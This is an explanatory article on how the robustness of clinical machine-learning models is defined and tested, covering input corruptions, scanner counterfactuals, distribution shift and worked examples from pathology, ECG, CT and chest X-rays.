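# Robustness of clinical AI: how it is tested, what can be guaranteed, and what inputs it requires

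## What robustness means for a clinical algorithm

A clinical algorithm takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, a heart trace, laboratory results or a written history, and returns a diagnosis, a risk score or a recommendation. Many are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Robustness is how well the algorithm maintains a stated level of performance when its data changes in stated ways. These changes can range from a little extra noise in a heart trace to a move to another hospital with different scanners and sicker patients.

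Interest in robustness comes from the gap between how algorithms are developed and how they are used. Some have matched or beaten experts in published comparisons, but Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, point out that developers usually do not test them under real clinical conditions. They draw a parallel with thalidomide. Clinical trials did not reveal the drug's harm to newborns, and the scandal led to the monitoring of drugs after their release. An algorithm can likewise behave unexpectedly with patients or equipment that its developers never tried.

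### From the patient to the answer

Suppose a surgeon removes a piece of breast tissue and a hospital wants an algorithm to tell whether it contains cancer. Several steps lie between the tissue and the answer, and the data can change at each one even if the disease does not. *Data and artificial intelligence assessment methods (DAISAM) reference* (Balachandran, Cabitza and colleagues, 2020) describes these steps. It is a draft for a joint focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communication technology, and the World Health Organization (WHO).

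Images of tissue vary because patients' bodies differ and because laboratories prepare the tissue differently. A technician cuts the tissue into thin slices and stains them, and a thicker slice or a stronger stain makes the same tumour look darker in the image.

A slide scanner, the sensor here, then turns the slide into numbers. It adds random error, which differs from one reading to the next, and systematic error, which shifts all readings in the same direction. Engineers express random error through the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean reading minus the instrument's offset, divided by the standard deviation of the readings. If repeated readings of one spot average 210, with an offset of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the ratio is (210 − 10)/4, or 50. A lamp that has lost 5% of its brightness causes systematic error, which averaging doesn't remove. Engineers measure both kinds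 of error by scanning a phantom, an object with known properties.

The scanner's own software usually corrects the readings before it saves a file. Other programs then filter out noise, correct the geometry, even out the colours and stitch the pieces of the picture together. In CT, software computes the picture from X-ray measurements, and a different setting gives a smoother or grainier image of the same chest. A model can learn these device-specific features from its training data and then do badly with another device. ITU's *Artificial intelligence technical test specification* (2023) therefore recommends testing an algorithm on data from different hardware and different built-in software.

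Storing an image can also alter it, because lossy compression permanently discards detail. Whether the loss matters depends on the task, and Balachandran and colleagues describe a way to test this. They use a program to outline single cells in a microscope image before and after compression, then compare the cells' areas. After careful calibration, they also simulate the camera's noise and measure how much the areas vary from noise alone. If compression changes the areas by less than that variation, it adds little error beyond what the camera's noise already causes.

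The input signal is the data about one patient that reaches the model after the sensor and all the processing. Even the last step can vary, because some algorithms give exactly the expected result only on certain combinations of hardware and software.

Because these variations multiply, three staining protocols, four scanners and two compression settings make 24 routes by which the same tissue can reach the model, and the training examples have to cover them all. Balachandran and colleagues therefore advise using a single processing route or, where that is impossible, training examples from each route. Software can also make images from different instruments more alike, for example by resampling one with 500-nanometre pixels and another with 400-nanometre pixels to the same pixel size and sharpness.

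### Training data, test data and the basic measures

Developers divide their labelled cases into three groups. They fit the model's internal parameters on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as which features to include, and use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance. The separation must also apply to data preparation. If developers even out brightness with an average taken over all cases, for example, some information from the test set leaks into training. Testing on cases from hospitals, devices or periods that supplied no training data is called external validation, which is unrelated to the validation set despite the name.

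In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 slides, 100 show cancer and 900 do not. An algorithm correctly flags 90 of the slides with cancer and wrongly flags 45 of the healthy ones. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it catches, is 90/100, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 855/900, or 95%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 945/1,000, or 94.5%. Jacob Yerushalmy introduced the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947 for diagnosing tuberculosis from X-rays, and ITU's *Common unified terms in artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the focus group's glossary, still uses his definitions.

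Most models first produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two diseased cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy case, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

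If a scanner fault now halves every score, the order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC. But at the threshold of 0.35, the algorithm flags only one of the two diseased cases it used to flag, because their scores have dropped to 0.45 and 0.2. Sensitivity has fallen from 100% to 50%, so someone who checked only the AUC would wrongly conclude that the algorithm is robust.

### A draft measure and its trouble

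Balachandran and colleagues propose a simple measure of robustness. One records the accuracy on unaltered data, applies a perturbation (a defined change to the input, such as added noise or blur) and records the accuracy again. The measure is

(accuracy without perturbation − accuracy with perturbation) / size of the perturbation

so it gives the accuracy lost per unit of change, and a low value means a robust model.

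Suppose two classifiers, algorithms that sort cases into categories, are tested with the same blur, of size 1. Accuracy falls from 95% to 85% for classifier A and from 80% to 79% for classifier B. B is ten times as robust, because it loses one point and A loses ten. But A is more accurate with or without the blur, so a hospital that cares about accuracy and expects no worse blur than this should choose A.

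A classifier that labels every slide "no cancer" is perfectly robust by this measure, because no perturbation can change its output and its loss is therefore zero. Its accuracy on the 1,000 slides above is 90%, which is higher than A's accuracy under blur, but its sensitivity is zero because it misses every cancer.

The denominator, which is the size of the change to the input, also causes problems. Blur is measured in pixels and rotation in degrees, so their losses per unit can't be compared, and a reworded sentence in a patient's history has no obvious size. Accuracy may also fall unevenly as the change grows. Suppose a model scores 95% without blur, 93% at two pixels and 63% at four. It loses one point per pixel when tested at two pixels and eight per pixel when tested at four, so a test that stopped at two would miss most of the drop.

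The measure stayed a draft. According to ITU's page *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*, the group started in July 2018 to develop a standardised framework for assessing health AI and closed on 30 September 2023, when the Global Initiative on AI for Health took over its work. The test specification that the group approved in March 2023 leaves the choice of metrics to the document that contained the draft measure. Six months later, ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) listed that document as archived and not approved for publication. The approved glossary defines reliability and reproducibility but not robustness. A draft standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, DIS 24029-3, also measures a loss. It includes robustness assessment by performance drops and a separate part on specifying the expected behaviour.

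### The four parts of a robustness claim

To be usable, a robustness claim needs four parts: the set of changes, the performance measure, the tolerated loss and the baseline accuracy. Let D be the unaltered test data, T the set of changes and M the performance measure. The claim is then that M(D) equals a stated baseline and that

M(D) − M(t(D)) ≤ ε for every change t in T,

where ε is the tolerated loss. For the breast tissue, a complete claim could be that blur of up to two pixels lowers sensitivity by at most 2 percentage points from a baseline of 94%, with the threshold held fixed. With the baseline in view, nobody would mistake the classifier that always answers "no cancer" for a good one, since its sensitivity starts at zero. Classifier A's larger loss would likewise appear next to its higher starting point.

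Whether to tolerate a loss of sensitivity or of specificity is a medical judgement. In a set of 100 diseased and 900 healthy slides, losing two percentage points of sensitivity means two more missed cancers, while losing two points of specificity means 18 more false alarms. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023) warns that technical criteria may be clinically irrelevant and advises involving health experts in test design. A good result on stored slides also does not replace a clinical study. ITU's framework for clinical evaluation (2023) treats algorithmic validation and clinical validation as separate phases, after a check of the model's purpose and before ongoing monitoring.

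Robustness is easy to confuse with accuracy and repeatability. Accuracy measures performance on one fixed set of data, not how it changes when the data change. Repeatability means that the same input gives the same answer each time. An algorithm that no longer changes after its release can be perfectly repeatable but not robust, because it can still reverse its answer when a technician rescans a slide and produces a slightly different image.

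Generalisation is performance on new cases. Balachandran and colleagues distinguish new cases from the same place, which are easier for the model, from cases from another region, period or stage of disease. Generalisation to the second kind overlaps with robustness, because robustness also covers distribution shift, a difference between the population of inputs in development and the population in use. But researchers can also test robustness without new patients, by altering the cases they already have.

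Fairness concerns how well an algorithm works for different groups of people. An algorithm can be robust but unfair if its sensitivity is 95% in one group of patients and 75% in another, and both figures stay the same under every perturbation. Averages can also hide a lack of robustness in one group. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients and loses ten percentage points of accuracy under a perturbation while everyone else loses none, overall accuracy falls by only one point.

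### Eight concepts in the medical literature

Researchers have used "robustness" far more loosely than the four parts would allow. On 1 March 2023, Balendran and colleagues searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and Web of Science for studies of models that support diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decisions. They also checked Google Scholar, conference sites and reference lists. The databases returned 8,585 records, or 6,920 without duplicates, and 274 remained after screening. The reviewers excluded papers that called a model robust without making clear in what sense. Because one paper can cover several models or kinds of data, they divided the 274 records into 526 combinations of medical specialty, model type, data type and robustness concept. One reviewer grouped the notions of robustness into eight concepts and refined them in discussion with a second reviewer.

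| Concept | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input perturbations and alterations | The input, usually by accident, during measurement or processing | Noise, blur, rotation, image compression |
| Missing data | Part of the input is absent | A laboratory value that nobody recorded |
| Label noise | The labels used in training are uncertain | Treatment decisions standing in for diagnoses |
| Imbalanced data | One outcome is much rarer than the others | Deaths making up 11% of a set of COVID-19 cases |
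| Feature extraction and selection | The features the model uses, and how reliably software extracts them | Ultrasound features under different contrast settings |
| Model specification and learning | The developers' choices of settings and training method | Performance across several training settings |
| External data and domain shift | The population, care setting or equipment | CT scans with another scanner or radiation dose |
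| Adversarial attacks | The input, altered on purpose to change the answer | Replaced words in clinical notes |

Input perturbations and alterations came up most often, in 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data least often, in 15 (3%). These counts reflect what researchers have studied and are a poor guide to what endangers patients. They depend partly on the choice of model and data. For example, adversarial attacks, which are deliberately altered inputs, appeared only in work on deep learning (models built from many-layered neural networks). The reviewers note that these inputs come from people who develop or validate models and do not occur in real clinical settings.

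About half of the concepts concern how developers build a model and only indirectly what happens to a patient's data later. A developer who reports robustness to label noise, for example, isn't addressing a nurse's question about whether the algorithm copes with a loose electrode. The classification also depends on the search, because Balendran and colleagues looked mainly for the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", and concede that "stability" or "reliability" might have led them to different studies. Their cut-off also predates most medical work on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. When they checked again on 29 October 2024, they found two eligible studies of such models.

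The hospital with the breast tissue slides has three questions to answer. The first is how to test whether the algorithm keeps working when the slides, the scanner or the patients change. The second is what training and testing can guarantee, since testing can find errors but cannot prove there are none, a principle that ITU's test specification takes from ordinary software. Any guarantee holds only for the changes it names, so the third question is what conditions an input's signal, device, settings and patient must meet before the hospital may rely on the algorithm's answer.

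## Testing by altering the input

Testers can check whether an algorithm copes with a change in its input by making that change to cases whose correct answer is already known. For example, they can slightly blur copies of archived breast tissue slides that have a confirmed diagnosis. Each blurred copy shows the same tumour as the original, so it needs no new label, and if the algorithm's answer changes, the blur is the only possible cause. Researchers call this kind of change to the input a corruption.

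### From a list of changes to a limit

The tester traces the signal from the patient to the model and lists what could plausibly vary at each step. For microscope slides, the list might include thicker tissue slices, a dimmer lamp, poor focus and stronger image compression.

Each change needs a scale of severity. Some scales come from physics. An X-ray detector's count of N photons varies randomly by about √N, so halving the dose raises the relative noise by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Other scales need clinical judgement. Technicians know how crookedly children place their hands on an X-ray plate, and a pathologist can mark the level of blur at which she would send a slide back. Testing can sensibly stop at that level, because if an expert can no longer see the tumour, the original label is no longer a fair standard for the algorithm.

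The tester alters every case in the test set at every severity, keeps the decision threshold fixed, and plots performance against severity. The breaking point is the severity at which performance drops from the baseline by more than the tolerated loss.

### A worked example with a heart trace

Suppose a detector looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in electrocardiograms. All the figures in this example are invented. A heart trace swings above and below zero, so its mean reading says little about the strength of the signal. Engineers compare the power of the signal with the power of the noise instead, where power is the average of the squared readings, and they express the ratio in decibels (dB):

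signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(signal power / noise power)

The tester has 400 nearly noise-free ECG traces from patients with atrial fibrillation, to which she adds recorded noise from tense muscles. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the power of the noise; at 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. To bring a trace with a signal power of 0.04 mV² to 12 dB, she adds noise with a power of 0.04/10^1.2, or about 0.0025 mV².

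| Signal-to-noise ratio | Cases detected (of 400) | Sensitivity | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 380 | 95% | – |
| 24 dB | 380 | 95% | 0 |
| 18 dB | 376 | 94% | 1 |
| 12 dB | 372 | 93% | 2 |
| 6 dB | 344 | 86% | 9 |
| 0 dB | 248 | 62% | 33 |

If the hospital tolerates a loss of three points, sensitivity must stay at 92% or more. A straight line between the results at 12 and 6 dB crosses 92% at about 11.1 dB. But the real curve may drop steeply just below 12 dB, so 12 dB is the safer limit without further tests between those two levels.

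The tester knew the noise level because she added the noise. A device in use has no clean copy of the trace, so it has to estimate the level. If the estimate can be up to 2 dB too favourable, the device should accept only traces that it rates at 14 dB or better.

Specificity needs its own curve because noise can also make a regular rhythm look irregular. The limit applies only to muscle noise. A loose electrode causes jumps in the signal that can look like heartbeats, and these jumps might do more harm than muscle noise at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

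### Corruption error and flips

A single score is convenient for comparing models across many corruptions. In 2019 the computer scientists Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich proposed one for classifiers of ordinary photographs, which they tested with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. For one kind of corruption,

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / sum of a reference model's error rates at the same severities

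and the mean corruption error is the average over all kinds. Their reference was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The division puts blur and rotation on a common scale, which the focus group's draft measure could not do.

Suppose a model's error rates are 10, 12, 15, 20 and 28%, which add up to 85, and the reference model's add up to 170. The corruption error is 85/170, or 50%. This figure is lower partly because the model was more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images from each of its five error rates. If the clean errors are 8% for the model and 18% for the reference, the relative corruption error is (85 − 40)/(170 − 90), or 56%.

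The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure it on sequences in which an image changes slightly at each step. If a tester rotates a slide by one degree ten times and the answer changes at two of the ten steps, the flip rate is 20%.

Counting flips can reveal instability that doesn't show up in sensitivity. In the heart-trace example, the detector found eight fewer cases at 12 dB than without noise. It might have missed 14 cases that it had found before and found six that it had missed, which would make 20 flips among 400 traces, or 5%. Counting flips also needs no labels, so a hospital can do it with its own undiagnosed cases, although it won't learn which of the two answers was right.

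### Early tests on health algorithms

The ITU/WHO focus group tried out its draft methods in 2020. *ML4H Auditing* (Oala, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) reports audits of an algorithm that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina, another that looks for Alzheimer's disease in brain measurements, and a third that classifies white blood cells for leukaemia diagnosis. The retina audit includes results for 16 kinds of corruption at three severities.

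They cite Hendrycks and Dietterich for the score, but their figures match a different formula, which divides the extra error by the total error under corruption and uses no reference model. For brightness changes, the errors at the three severities add up to 1.48. The clean error is about 0.22, or 0.67 when counted three times, so the extra error is 0.81 and the score is 0.81/1.48, or 0.55. A model whose error doubles from 2% to 4% scores 0.5, and so does a model whose error doubles from 20% to 40%, although the second makes ten times as many additional mistakes.

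The retina algorithm's average error under brightness changes was 49%, more than twice its error on clean images. Oala and colleagues nevertheless describe it as highly robust to these changes because its score is low compared with those for most other corruptions. Under imitation frost, the average error was 99%. The algorithm had only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have been wrong only about half the time. The 99% error needs an explanation before anyone relies on the scores.

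The blood-cell algorithm withstood most corruptions in a test with 73 images, though some corruptions made it more confident in its wrong answers. The Alzheimer's algorithm takes a table of numbers as input. When the auditors added noise to the patient's age and brain measurements, the scores shifted noticeably.

The auditors themselves call frost, a corruption meant for outdoor photographs, unsuitable for medicine. They could not yet simulate the damage that laboratories do see, such as cells changing shape as a blood sample ages. MedMNIST-C, a benchmark from 2024, applies corruptions chosen to suit each type of medical image.

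One test altered X-rays in ways that radiologists would recognise. It examined a bone-age program, which estimates how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand. The program, made by the company 16Bit, won a 2017 contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. Santomartino, Putman and colleagues (2025) summarise the test in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)*, and its full results appeared in 2024.

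The researchers tested the program on 1,425 images from the contest and 1,202 from another collection not used to develop it. They rotated and flipped the images, changed brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted the pixels and added the marker showing which hand was pictured. They counted an error as clinically significant if it changed the diagnosis of normal, delayed or advanced development, with the boundaries at two standard deviations from the child's actual age.

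On unaltered images, the program did about as well on the new collection as on the contest images. Every change except the added marker made it significantly worse. One change was to turn the images upside down, which a radiologist would simply reverse. According to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report from the conference where the team presented the work, this raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months. The average predicted age fell from 135.2 to 97.8 months, or from about eleven years to about eight, and there were 30% more clinically significant errors.

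At the conference, a representative of 16Bit asked how often such changes occur in practice. Samantha Santomartino, who presented the results, conceded that some were extreme, but said that rotated and oversaturated images are not uncommon and that milder changes also caused errors. The test did not measure how often each change occurs, which determines how many patients it affects. An upside-down image is simple to fix, since software or a technician can check the orientation before the program runs. Santomartino and colleagues recommend quality control of the images and oversight by physicians.

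### Altering the finished image or the raw measurement

Rotating a finished image reproduces a real rotation well, but adding noise to a finished CT image does not reproduce real CT noise. A CT scanner measures how much radiation passes through the body from many angles, and software then computes the image from these measurements. Real noise enters at the measurement stage, and its strength depends on the patient's body.

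If Q photons enter a path of length d, an average of Q × e^(−μd) reach the end, where μ describes how strongly the material absorbs X-rays. For water, μ is about 0.18 per centimetre. With 2.5 million photons, about 68,000 get through 20 cm of water and about 1,900 get through 40 cm. By the square-root rule, the relative noise is 0.4% on the short path and 2.3% on the long one, six times as much. Computing the image then spreads this uneven noise across it in a characteristic texture. Adding random noise of the same strength to every pixel reproduces neither the unevenness nor the texture.

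In *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation*, Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024) simulate changes in the scanner's measurements using only finished images. They remove the existing noise from an image, calculate what a scanner would have measured, add noise to those measurements and compute a new image. They adjust the simulation until its noise has the same texture as the original's, then lower the simulated dose. To imitate a metal implant, they add a simulated steel cylinder to the spine before calculating the measurements, and the new image shows the bright and dark streaks that metal causes in real scans. To imitate movement, they tilt all the slices above or below a certain point.

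For the reconstruction, the researchers guess parts of the scanner's geometry and treat everything outside the image as air, even where the image cuts off part of the patient. They simulate movement as a single tilt between slices and leave out breathing while a slice is being scanned.

They tested several models on 30 scans with outlined livers and 30 with outlined lung nodules. Their main measure, the Dice score, is twice the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two sizes. If the expert outlines 100 voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) and the model outlines 80, with 72 in both, the score is 144/180, or 0.8. For each kind of damage, they averaged the loss in Dice score across the severities, using chosen weights.

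| Liver model | Dice score, unaltered | Average loss from noise | Average loss from metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-UNet | 0.808 | 0.123 | 0.111 |
| 3D-UNet with narrowed intensity range | 0.908 | 0.217 | 0.155 |
| nnU-Net | 0.962 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

3D-UNet is a common neural network for outlining organs, and nnU-Net is a procedure that trains several such networks and selects the best combination. Narrowing the intensity range, which discards brightness values outside those typical of the liver and its surroundings, made 3D-UNet more accurate on clean scans but less robust, because the same noise is larger relative to a narrow range. Highton and colleagues point out that a hospital could not see this step inside a commercial product but could detect its effect by testing the product on altered scans.

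Despite the larger loss, the narrowed range still scores no worse on these averages. Subtracting the average loss from noise leaves a score of 0.691 with the narrowed range and 0.685 without it, and subtracting the average loss from metal leaves 0.753 and 0.697. Noise therefore removes most of the advantage of narrowing the range.

The weights affect the result too. For noise in the lung scans, the researchers based each noise level's weight on how often it occurs in the data, and the mildest added level received over 80% of the total weight. Such a score estimates the average loss at a hospital with similar scans but gives little information about where a model fails, so a hospital that wants to set an input limit still needs the whole curve.

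When the researchers placed the simulated movement right next to a lung nodule, some models outlined the nodule better than before, because the break in the image coincided with the nodule's edge. The researchers had used the expert's outline to position the damage, which revealed part of the correct answer to the models. They now recommend random positions. Five of the six authors work for the company Aival, one of them as its founder, and the test used only 30 scans per dataset, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

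### Several changes at once

Real images go through every step of the signal chain, and a model might withstand each change alone but fail when they combine. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoDA* on four models that classify medical images by comparing them with written descriptions. They altered images in up to three stages: uneven shading, as from a scanner; changed brightness and contrast, as on a display; and reduced resolution with compression, as when a hospital exports a file. For each image, a program searched for the settings most likely to produce a wrong answer. The altered image had to score at least 0.8 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

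There were 200 images of each type, half of them with disease. When the input was altered, the accuracy of one model, Rad-CLIP, fell from 93% to 50.5% on brain MRI and from 85.5% to 28% on chest X-rays. On abdominal CT, the four models were right only 50 to 57.5% of the time before any change, which is close to guessing, so the further drop there is weak evidence about their robustness.

These figures are for the worst setting found for each image separately. A hospital's export software usually applies one setting to every image, and the loss from any one setting within the same range will normally be smaller. A later section on attacks covers searching for the worst change.

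Chen and colleagues conclude that chained changes do more damage than single ones. On chest X-rays, Rad-CLIP's accuracy was 68% with only shading changes, 52% with only export changes and 40% with only display changes, compared with 28% in the full test. But the full test uses the most damaging of seven options for each image, including the three single stages. Having more options would lower accuracy even if the stages did not interact. Showing an interaction would require comparing the three-stage chain alone with each single stage.

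The researchers also asked general-purpose AI models from the GPT and Gemini families to judge whether images were technically sound. They were fairly reliable on unaltered images but much less reliable on altered ones, so a hospital can't rely on a second AI model alone to catch such changes.

### The same patient on another scanner

Two scanners differ in many ways at once, and nobody can describe all the differences as changes in brightness or noise. Scanning every patient on both machines would show the effect of these differences but would expose patients to extra radiation. Researchers have therefore trained generative models to produce images called counterfactuals, which show how a patient's X-ray might have looked on another machine.

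Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generator trained on many images, each labelled with its scanner. The generator compresses an image into a set of numbers, then rebuilds it from those numbers and the scanner label. Since the label already accounts for the scanner's typical look, the numbers should mainly describe the patient. To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep the numbers, change the label (for example, from "Philips" to another manufacturer), and have the generator rebuild the image.

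They then checked whether performance on these counterfactual images predicts performance on real ones. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's machines and tested them on real X-rays from another manufacturer's, matched for patients' ages and the share with pneumonia. They compared the change in performance on the real images with the change on counterfactual images and with the effects of five simple alterations, to gamma (mid-tone brightness), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises, across all thresholds for flagging a patient, the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

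Performance dropped substantially when the classifiers moved to Philips machines. Estimates of the change from the counterfactual images were off by 0.017 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the simple alterations underestimated the drop and were off by 0.041 to 0.045. Performance improved when the classifiers moved to machines from the manufacturer IDC. Only the counterfactual images showed an improvement, although the estimate from blur was about as close to the actual change.

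Over both moves, the correlation between predicted and real changes was 0.93 for the counterfactual test and 0.30 for the best simple alteration. But much of the 0.93 may come from telling the two moves apart. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, was 0.49. It is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by all pairs. The 18 classifiers, nine for each move, form 153 pairs, of which 81 contain one classifier from each move. If the test predicted the right direction of change for all 18, it would order those 81 pairs correctly and reach a τ of 81/153, or 0.53, even with no skill at ranking the classifiers within a move.

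So the test seems to have predicted the effect of a given change of scanner, but not which classifier would handle it best. A hospital choosing between products for a scanner it already has needs the second prediction. The result was better for a change in the patients' recorded sex, where τ was 0.70.

For mammography classifiers that rate breast density, the counterfactual test predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but underestimated its size, especially for one older scanner. For another scanner, all five simple alterations came closer to the real result than the counterfactual test did.

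The comparison favours the generator in one respect, because it was trained on images from the target scanners. Those images had no diagnoses attached and came from patients outside the test. The simple alterations used no such information, and each had only one fixed strength. Because the generator needs images from the target scanner, the method can't predict the effect of a scanner from which no images exist yet.

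The main objection is that the generator may be wrong, and there is no real second image to check it against. If one hospital's scanner is used mostly for sicker patients, the generator may learn signs of illness as part of that scanner's look. It might also smooth away a faint patch of pneumonia, and the classifier would then be marked wrong for missing a disease that is no longer visible. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on causal assumptions that may not hold, and they leave a check by radiologists to future work. Agreement with real results on two datasets is good evidence for the changes they tested, but a hospital should repeat that comparison before trusting the generator on a different scanner or disease.

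### Choosing which changes to test

Choosing tests is harder for foundation models because one model can serve many purposes. In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) recorded what evidence of robustness developers offered for over 50 such models. The article is a short comment rather than a systematic review, so the shares it reports are a rough guide.

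| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Similar performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| None | 31.4% |
| Tests at external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean that only three were tested on shifted data and two on synthetic data. Xian and colleagues note that similar performance on several datasets is weak evidence of robustness, because usually nobody knows how the datasets differ. If two hospitals use the same scanner, a model can do equally well at both and still fail on a different scanner.

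One proposal starts from the intended use. For each task, developers would write down which kinds of damage to the input are likely and which performance measure must not get worse, then turn each item into a few tests. The proposal's example is a program that drafts reports on MRI scans. Its list includes scanners from the four largest vendors, different contrasts and resolutions, common imaging artefacts and images that are not MRI scans. The program may refuse to answer when image quality is too low. For programs that read text, the list would include typing errors and rephrased questions.

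The alternative is to test every change within a set mathematical distance of the original, for example every image whose pixel values differ from the original's by less than a set total. Such a test can support a mathematical guarantee, but it includes many images that no scanner would produce. It can also leave out common ones, because shifting an X-ray by a few pixels can change many pixel values while hardly changing how the image looks to a radiologist.

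A list based on the intended use takes less work to test and is easier for doctors to check, but it contains only the problems somebody thought of. Images from other hospitals can contain problems nobody listed, but developers had tested only about a tenth of the models at external sites.

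## Testing on other hospitals, devices and patients

External validation, or testing on cases from elsewhere, can uncover problems that nobody listed in advance. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, add that these cases should differ from the training data naturally rather than through artificial alteration.

A drawback of testing at another hospital is that many things change at once, unlike when a slide is blurred. The second hospital may have a different scanner, sicker patients and pathologists who use a different threshold for calling tissue malignant.

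### Kinds of shift

Statisticians sort these differences by which probabilities change. Let x be an input and y its label.

Covariate shift, or changed inputs, means that the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of disease for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a hospital with older patients takes more X-rays that show enlarged hearts, but a given X-ray still indicates the same probability of disease. People usually count a new scanner as covariate shift too, although it can also change p(y | x), because a grey patch that meant fluid on the old scanner may mean nothing on the new one.

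Prevalence shift is a change in disease frequency, p(y), while diseased and healthy cases each look the same as before. The breast tissue algorithm gave 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones on the earlier test set of 1,000 slides, 10% of which showed cancer, so 67% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of slides show cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones among 10,000 slides, so 15% are right. Yet accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to about 95%.

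Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, so that the same input gets a different label. For example, one hospital may record pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentions it as a possibility, and another only when the radiologist is sure. A change in how common a disease is also alters p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input, because a shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common. Here, concept shift means only a change in p(y | x) that disease frequency doesn't explain.

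*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) divides shift more finely, into population, acquisition, prevalence, annotation and manifestation shift. In manifestation shift, the disease itself looks different, for instance because patients come to hospital at a later stage.

### Why a fall in accuracy doesn't identify the cause

Suppose the breast tissue algorithm's accuracy falls from 94.5% to 92.5% at a new hospital. Each kind of shift could produce exactly this fall in a test of 1,000 slides:

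| Situation | Cancers found | Healthy slides cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 90 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 90% | 95% | 94.5% |
| Cancer is more frequent | 450 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| The stain is darker | 70 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 70% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Pathologists define cancer more widely | 90 of 120 | 835 of 880 | 75% | 94.9% | 92.5% |

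In the last row, pathologists at the new hospital diagnose cancer on 20 borderline slides that those at the original hospital would have called healthy, and the algorithm classifies all 20 as healthy.

If only how common the disease is differs between the hospitals, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so they can help identify this cause. They hardly help determine whether performance fell because of a darker stain or a wider definition of the disease. To test this, one panel of pathologists could relabel the slides from both hospitals by the same rule. If the fall in performance then disappears, the difference in definition caused it.

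A different mix of patients can also lower sensitivity, even when nothing else has changed. Suppose the algorithm finds 95% of large tumours and 70% of small ones. At the original hospital 80% of tumours are large, so sensitivity is 90% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70). At the new one only 40% are large, so it is 80%. To correct for this, a tester can draw new cases with the original mix, or keep all the cases and reweight them, so that each large tumour counts twice (0.8/0.4) and each small one counts a third (0.2/0.6). If the reweighted sensitivity is 90%, the mix of tumour sizes explains the whole fall, but if it is 84%, something else accounts for six points of the fall.

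Both methods correct only for characteristics that the hospitals recorded. Neither works for a group that is missing from the new data, because there are no cases from that group to weight.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

The standard example of a misleading internal test is a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

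The pooled AUC of 0.931 overstated how well the model detected pneumonia within either hospital. The AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Pooling raised it because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In about 73% of random pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Always ranking Mount Sinai higher gets all those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and a coin toss gets half of them right. This rule therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86 without examining the lungs, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for it.

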